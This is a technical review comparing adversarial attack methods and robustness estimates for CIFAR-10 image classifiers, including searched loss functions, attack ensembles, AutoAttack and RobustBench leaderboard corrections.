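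No published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to use a language model to write the loss for a gradient attack on an image classifier. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks found by evolutionary search, and those it describes for image classifiers evolve the altered pixels or hidden triggers in the training data. Writing a loss looks well suited to current language models, because a loss is a few lines of code and a short PGD run gives each attempt a score. AutoLoss-AR's formulas would be the natural baseline, and the fitness test could include classifiers with badly scaled logits from the start.

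## How far do robustness estimates fall, and what causes the fall?

On three models that both papers attacked, the chains found by Mao and colleagues leave lower robust accuracy than the formulas found by Xia and colleagues. The formulas beat the best handmade loss by up to 2.4 points, and the chains beat AutoAttack by less than 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, but these margins aren't directly comparable because AutoAttack is a much harder baseline than any single loss.

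All three are ordinary adversarially trained networks. Their robust accuracy is 2.5 to 2.7 points lower under the best chain than under one run of PGD on cross-entropy, and most of that fall comes from using a better loss. After AutoAttack, the chains lower it by at most another 0.23 points. Falls of tens of points, like some that Yao and colleagues found, come mostly from unusual defences.

### Three models that several papers attacked

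Results from different papers are comparable only if the attacks targeted the same network with the same perturbation budget. AutoAttack is a convenient check because the evaluator has no settings to choose.

For Carmon and colleagues' 2019 model, Croce and Hein, Mao and colleagues, Yao and colleagues and the RobustBench leaderboard all report 59.53%. For Hendrycks and colleagues' 2019 model, Mao and colleagues and RobustBench both report 54.92%. Mao and colleagues attribute the third model to Madry and colleagues, but their AutoAttack figure of 49.25% is the one RobustBench lists for a ResNet-50 from Engstrom and colleagues' software library. RobustBench lists 44.04% for Madry's own network.

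Xia and colleagues did not run AutoAttack. They took their models from RobustBench, though, and their accuracies on unaltered images match the leaderboard's.

TRADES fails the check, with a robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 51.28% in Mao and colleagues' tests and 53.08% on RobustBench. The leaderboard used a budget of 0.031 for this model instead of 8/255, which is about 0.0314. In Xia and colleagues' tests, raising the budget from 8/255 to 10/255 lowered robust accuracy by about ten points, so the leaderboard's smaller budget should explain only about half a point of the 1.8-point gap. Mao and colleagues probably attacked a different TRADES network from the one on RobustBench.

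These are the results for the three models that pass:

| Attack at 8/255 | Gradient steps per image | Carmon (%) | Engstrom (%) | Hendrycks (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 61.87 | 51.85 | 57.25 |
| APGD, cross-entropy, ten restarts | 1,000 | 61.29 | 51.27 | 56.76 |
| Best of five handmade attacks, one run each | 100 | 60.60 | 51.77 | 56.39 |
| MultiTargeted, nine classes | 900 | 60.74 | 50.12 | 55.23 |
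| Best searched formula | 100 | 59.80 | 50.07 | 55.13 |
| ODI-PGD, 20 restarts | 3,200 | 59.61 | 49.37 | 54.94 |
| AutoAttack | up to 1,900, plus Square | 59.53 | 49.25 | 54.92 |
| Adaptive AutoAttack | varies | 59.51 | – | – |
| ResNet-50 chain | 800 | 59.45 | 49.18 | 54.82 |
| Chain searched on each model | not given | 59.38 | 49.18 | 54.69 |

The first, third and fifth rows come from Xia and colleagues, the Adaptive AutoAttack figure from Yao and colleagues, and the rest from Mao and colleagues. ODI-PGD uses random class weights to choose its starting points, and Liu and colleagues later refined this idea.

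Differences of a tenth of a percentage point between papers mean little. Mao and colleagues also ran plain PGD with ten restarts, which reduced the three models' accuracy to 61.83%, 51.95% and 57.21%. Xia and colleagues got nearly the same figures from a single run, so small differences in code or settings can hide the effect of ten times the computation.

### Beating one loss and beating an ensemble

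On the three shared models, the best searched formula gave robustness estimates 0.80, 1.70 and 1.26 points lower than the best handmade attack did. AutoAttack's estimates are lower still, by another 0.27, 0.82 and 0.21 points.

The same holds for the other four models on which Xia and colleagues tested their five formulas. On all seven models, the robust accuracy RobustBench lists under AutoAttack is 0.21 to 0.94 percentage points lower than under the best formula. The formulas are still very efficient as single attacks. On the shared models, the best one used 100 gradient steps and achieved 68% to 91% of the drop in robust accuracy from PGD on cross-entropy to AutoAttack.

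Xia and colleagues also ran a new search on each of ten models, seven of which match a row on the CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 leaderboard. On three of the seven, AutoAttack's figure is lower by 0.15 to 0.25 points. On the other four, the searched loss ties with AutoAttack once and seems to beat it three times, by up to 0.24 points. But the leaderboards used the smaller budget of 0.031 for all of those models. If AutoAttack's figures fell by another half point at the full 8/255, all three wins would be reversed.

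The gain from joint maximisation also depends on the baseline. With five perturbations, Guo and colleagues' MOS-8 gave robustness estimates 1.85 to 3.51 points lower than five restarts of cross-entropy on 12 CIFAR-10 models. The AutoAttack estimates on RobustBench are 0.10 to 0.38 points lower than MOS-8's for all 12 models.

### Forty runs per image

Guo and colleagues did not compare AutoAttack with their ensemble of 40 runs per image, five for each of their eight losses, but the leaderboard makes that possible. Averages over the 12 models are:

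| Attack | Gradient steps per image | Average robust accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| APGD, cross-entropy, one run | 50 | 64.17 |
| APGD, cross-entropy, five restarts | 250 | 64.00 |
| MOS-8, five perturbations | 250 | 61.44 |
| Eight losses, five runs each | 2,000 | 61.23 |
| AutoAttack, from RobustBench | up to 1,900, plus Square | 61.20 |

The last two attacks give nearly the same robust accuracy on every model. The 40 runs left lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on three models, the same on two and higher on seven. They did better by at most 0.04 points (four images) and worse by at most 0.10 points (ten images).

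The two ensembles agree even though they use different attacks. Eight untargeted losses, four of them written by a search program, break almost as many images as AutoAttack, which includes targeted runs, FAB and Square. So on models like these, there may be few images left that a gradient attack of this size could still break.

The figures may not be close to the true robust accuracy, because both ensembles rely heavily on APGD and could miss the same images. For five of the 12 models, the original developers ran Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack alongside AutoAttack. Their RobustBench figures are 0.01 to 0.12 points below those from the 40 runs, so targeted runs can still find a few images that eight untargeted losses miss.

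### Four causes of a lower figure

A new attack often differs from its baseline in several ways at once. It may use a better loss, combine more varied losses, run for longer or aim at particular classes. These comparisons come closest to changing one thing at a time:

| Cause | Comparison | Gradient steps | Fall (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better loss | PGD on cross-entropy, then on the formula BS5 | 100 and 100 | 1.68–2.08 |
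| More varied losses | MultiTargeted alone, then with two untargeted losses | 900 and 800 | 0.21–0.62 |
| More computation | One run of APGD on cross-entropy, then ten restarts | 100 and 1,000 | 0.44–0.56 |
| Targeted runs | PGD on the margin loss, then MultiTargeted | equal | 0.46–0.63 |

The first three rows use the three shared models. The last uses Gowal and colleagues' results for Madry's CIFAR-10 network and TRADES.

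**Better loss.** The first row is the cleanest comparison because PGD, the number of steps and the images all stay the same. It also uses one formula throughout, rather than the best one for each model. The effect can be much larger when a model masks its gradients. Across the models trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness, Croce and Hein found that the margin loss left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, but never more than 5 points lower. DLR is therefore the safer choice for an evaluator who can run only one of these two losses on an unfamiliar model.

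**More varied losses.** Mao and colleagues' best ensemble beat MultiTargeted alone with slightly less computation, so the gain can't come from extra steps. Antoniou and colleagues saw a similar effect when they ran separate attacks on cross-entropy and the margin loss, keeping the total number of steps equal.

The third row compares single runs by Xia and colleagues with ten restarts by Mao and colleagues to estimate the effect of more computation, so part of the fall may come from differences in their code. Guo and colleagues made a similar comparison within one study, and five restarts of cross-entropy gained only 0.11 to 0.27 points over one run.

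Restarts seem to help more when their starting points differ in useful ways. ODI-PGD, which repeats a single attack 20 times, came within 0.12 points of AutoAttack on all three shared models. It used 3,200 gradient steps, while the ResNet-50 chain did slightly better with 800.

On the Carmon model, Croce and Hein measured 60.64% robust accuracy with untargeted DLR and 59.54% with targeted DLR. The targeted attack used 900 steps and the untargeted one used 500, but the extra steps probably don't explain the whole drop, since even doubling the number of restarts rarely lowers the estimate by a full point. Targeting different classes also varies the loss.

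The optimiser can also affect the estimate. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD. The PGD version that most often did best gave average robust accuracies of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with DLR. With the same number of iterations, APGD lowered these figures by 0.84, 0.96 and 1.94 points. But on the three shared models, switching Xia and colleagues' cross-entropy and margin attacks from PGD to APGD changed robust accuracy by at most 0.15 points.

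The falls in the table don't add up to the total fall, because the causes overlap. A targeted run or a few more restarts would also break many of the images that a better loss breaks, so whichever change the evaluator makes first will look the most important. For the same reason, a method compared only with plain cross-entropy can look far more useful than it would be as an addition to AutoAttack.

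### Which comparisons hold cost equal?

Papers report an attack's computation in steps, gradient evaluations, queries, minutes or GPU days. One step of PGD or APGD needs a forward and a backward pass, which count as two queries. Most of the other units can be roughly converted.

An image that survives all of AutoAttack takes 2,000 queries for the two APGD attacks and 5,000 for Square. FAB adds 1,800 if each of its iterations also takes two queries, which brings the total to about 8,800. The average is lower because AutoAttack skips images that an earlier attack has already broken. *Adversarial Frontiers* reports up to 7,566 queries per image for AutoAttack on its test models.

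| New attack and baseline | Queries, new attack | Queries, baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searched formula and handmade loss (Xia and colleagues) | 200 | 200 |
| Switched losses and single loss (Antoniou and colleagues) | 200 | 200 |
| MOS-8, five perturbations, and five cross-entropy restarts (Guo and colleagues) | 500 | 500 |
| MOS-8, five perturbations, and eight separate runs (Guo and colleagues) | 500 | 800 |
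| ResNet-50 chain and AutoAttack (Mao and colleagues) | 1,600 | about 8,800 |
| AutoAE and AutoAttack | about 2,000 | about 8,800 |
| Largest ensemble in *Adversarial Frontiers* and AutoAttack | 12,000 | up to 7,566 |

Only the first three comparisons use equal amounts of computation. Gowal and colleagues also gave PGD and MultiTargeted the same number of gradient steps, and Croce and Hein gave each loss the same number of iterations and restarts.

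Unequal computation matters less when the attack that uses less of it also breaks more images, because giving both attacks the same amount could hardly change which one wins. AutoAE beat AutoAttack on all 20 CIFAR-10 models in its $\ell_\infty$ test with less than a quarter of the queries, so its small lead doesn't come from extra computation. The comparison is harder to interpret when the attack that used more computation wins, as Yao and colleagues' attacks did on the models with random rotation.

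Attacks with equal query counts can still require different amounts of computation. A backward pass usually takes longer than a forward pass, so Square's 5,000 queries take less computing time than 2,500 steps of APGD. Measuring run time in minutes avoids this problem, but the result depends on the hardware, the software and the number of images that fit in memory at once.

The counts in the table exclude the search. On the Carmon model, AutoAttack ran in 638 minutes. Yao and colleagues' attack ran in 282 minutes, but finding it took another 575, so it took 857 minutes in total to break two more images than AutoAttack.

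### Choosing an attack on the test images

If an evaluator tries 20 attacks on the test set and reports only the lowest robust accuracy, that figure is still a valid upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy on that set, provided the model has no randomness. The same is true of Yao and colleagues' search.

To see why, let $r_S$ be the true robust accuracy on a set of images $S$, and $\hat r_S(a)$ the robust accuracy under attack $a$. Every valid attack leaves $\hat r_S(a) \ge r_S$, because it can break only images that are breakable. The lowest result therefore has the same property:

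$$\min_a \hat r_S(a) \ge r_S.$$

It makes no difference how the evaluator found the attacks or how many failed first. Averaging over random test sets also gives

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[\min_a \hat r_S(a)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}_S[r_S] = r,$$

where $r$ is the model's true robust accuracy on all images of that kind. So even as an estimate for new images, the selected figure is on average no lower than the truth.

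A single small test set can still give a very different estimate. The tutorial in *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, runs two of AutoAttack's attacks on the Carmon model with 50 test images and gets a robust accuracy of 52%. The full AutoAttack on all 10,000 images gives 59.53%. The 52% is a valid upper bound for those 50 images, which happen to be easier to break than most.

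Selection does make comparisons between attacks unfair. Suppose 20 attacks are equally strong, but their results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The lowest of the 20 results will be, on average, about 0.19 points below the mean. Compared with a single run of another equally strong and equally variable attack, the selected attack will therefore appear stronger by about 0.19 points on average. Only one lead over AutoAttack in the first table is larger than that, the 0.23 points on the Hendrycks model.

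An evaluator can make the comparison fair by giving both sides the same number of attempts, or by choosing the attack on one set of images and comparing it with the baseline on another. Mao and colleagues used separate sets, searching on 4,000 training images and reporting results on the 10,000 test images. Their lead over AutoAttack therefore doesn't come from selection on the test set, though it is small enough for other differences between runs to matter.

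Yao and colleagues chose attacks partly by their performance on the images used for the final result. They report a standard deviation of up to 0.2 points across searches on the same model, so their lead of 0.02 points on the Carmon model is not evidence that their attack is stronger.

Xia and colleagues compared the best of ten searched results with the best of five handmade ones on the test images. The larger number of searched results gives the searched losses only a tiny advantage. If all the attacks were equally strong, the best of ten would beat the best of five by about 0.4 standard deviations, or 0.04 points with the same standard deviation of 0.1 points. The smallest lead they found at 8/255 was 0.78 points.

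### RobustBench in 2026

In April 2026, the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had 99 rows, the newest from 2024. It lists each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known robust accuracy, and ranks models by the second figure, which was 73.71% for the top model.

The benchmark *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) accepts only models that have generally nonzero gradients, use no randomness, and don't run an optimisation loop while classifying an image. These rules exclude many of the defences on which AutoAttack does badly. The maintainers also invite outside attacks, partly to stop developers from building defences tailored to withstand AutoAttack.

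Outside attacks have produced a lower robust accuracy on 16 of the 99 rows. On 11 of them, the model's developers ran MultiTargeted as well as AutoAttack, which lowered robust accuracy by 0.01 to 0.13 points. On the other five, it fell by 0.37 to 11.10 points. The largest fall was on Xiao and colleagues' masking defence, where 30 restarts of Square and one of APGD on cross-entropy reduced robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

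Three of the remaining four models consist of an existing robust network with an extra component. MeanSparse changes the network's internal features by replacing values close to their average with the average itself. The third model adds a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation. The CIFAR-100 leaderboard has another MeanSparse model. For all four, AutoAttack got the effect of the extra component backwards:

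| Extra component | Original network, best known (%) | With component, AutoAttack (%) | With component, best known (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MeanSparse, larger CIFAR-10 network | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, smaller CIFAR-10 network | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

Each component seemed to raise robust accuracy by one to five points under AutoAttack, but under the best known attacks, every network was less robust with the component than without it. The better attacks on the MeanSparse models used APGD but replaced the component's gradient with a simpler function. On the neural ODE model, the evaluators also tested images that APGD had altered to fool the original network. These attacks were stronger because they used more useful gradients, so a search over loss functions alone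 might not have found the problem.

RobustBench marks AutoAttack's result as potentially unreliable for the neural ODE model and for Xiao and colleagues' defence, but not for the MeanSparse models. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a result is reliable just because it has no warning.

The fifth unusual model, MixedNUTS, combines two networks. An attack listed on RobustBench as "Adaptive AutoAttack" lowered the model's robustness estimate from 70.08% to 69.71%. It is unclear from the leaderboard whether this attack is Yao and colleagues' tool, Liu and colleagues' method or something else.

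On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, the robustness estimate for MixedNUTS also fell by 0.11 points under an outside attack. The estimates for two ordinary robust networks fell by 0.01 and 0.06 points under MALT, an attack published in 2024.

RobustBench doesn't always list the lowest published figure. It still gives 59.53% for the Carmon model, although Yao and colleagues reported 59.51% and Mao and colleagues 59.38%. It also keeps AutoAttack's figures for the Engstrom and Hendrycks models. Replacing all three with the chains' figures wouldn't change the models' rankings.

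### Do these differences change rankings?

Large corrections can change a model's rank. If RobustBench ranked CIFAR-10 models by AutoAttack alone, the larger MeanSparse model would be first instead of second, the smaller one third instead of seventh, and the neural ODE model fifth instead of 16th. MeanSparse would also lead the CIFAR-100 leaderboard. But a large correction doesn't always change the rank. Xiao and colleagues' defence lost 11.10 points and stayed in 94th place because no other model's score was close to it.

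The small corrections from MultiTargeted changed the order of only one pair of models. Under AutoAttack, a network from Gowal and colleagues has 62.80% robust accuracy and one from Sehwag and colleagues has 62.79%. MultiTargeted lowered the first to 62.76%, below the second. But RobustBench lists no MultiTargeted result for Sehwag's network, so Gowal's may rank lower only because its developers tested it more thoroughly. Each best known figure is a valid bound, but a ranking based on these figures is fair only if every model was tested with equally strong attacks.

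On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 29 of the 98 pairs of neighbouring models differ by 0.10 points or less, which is about the size of the gains that many searched attacks make over AutoAttack. A stronger attack could therefore reorder many of these pairs if it worked better on some models than on others.

The order within such a pair means little in any case. If exactly one of the two models survives the attack on a tenth of 10,000 test images, the difference between their robust accuracies has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so a gap of 0.10 points could easily be chance.

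Changing the perturbation budget affects the models' ranking more than switching between strong ensembles does. When *Adversarial Frontiers* varied $\epsilon$ under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, all ten of its ImageNet models moved at least two places.
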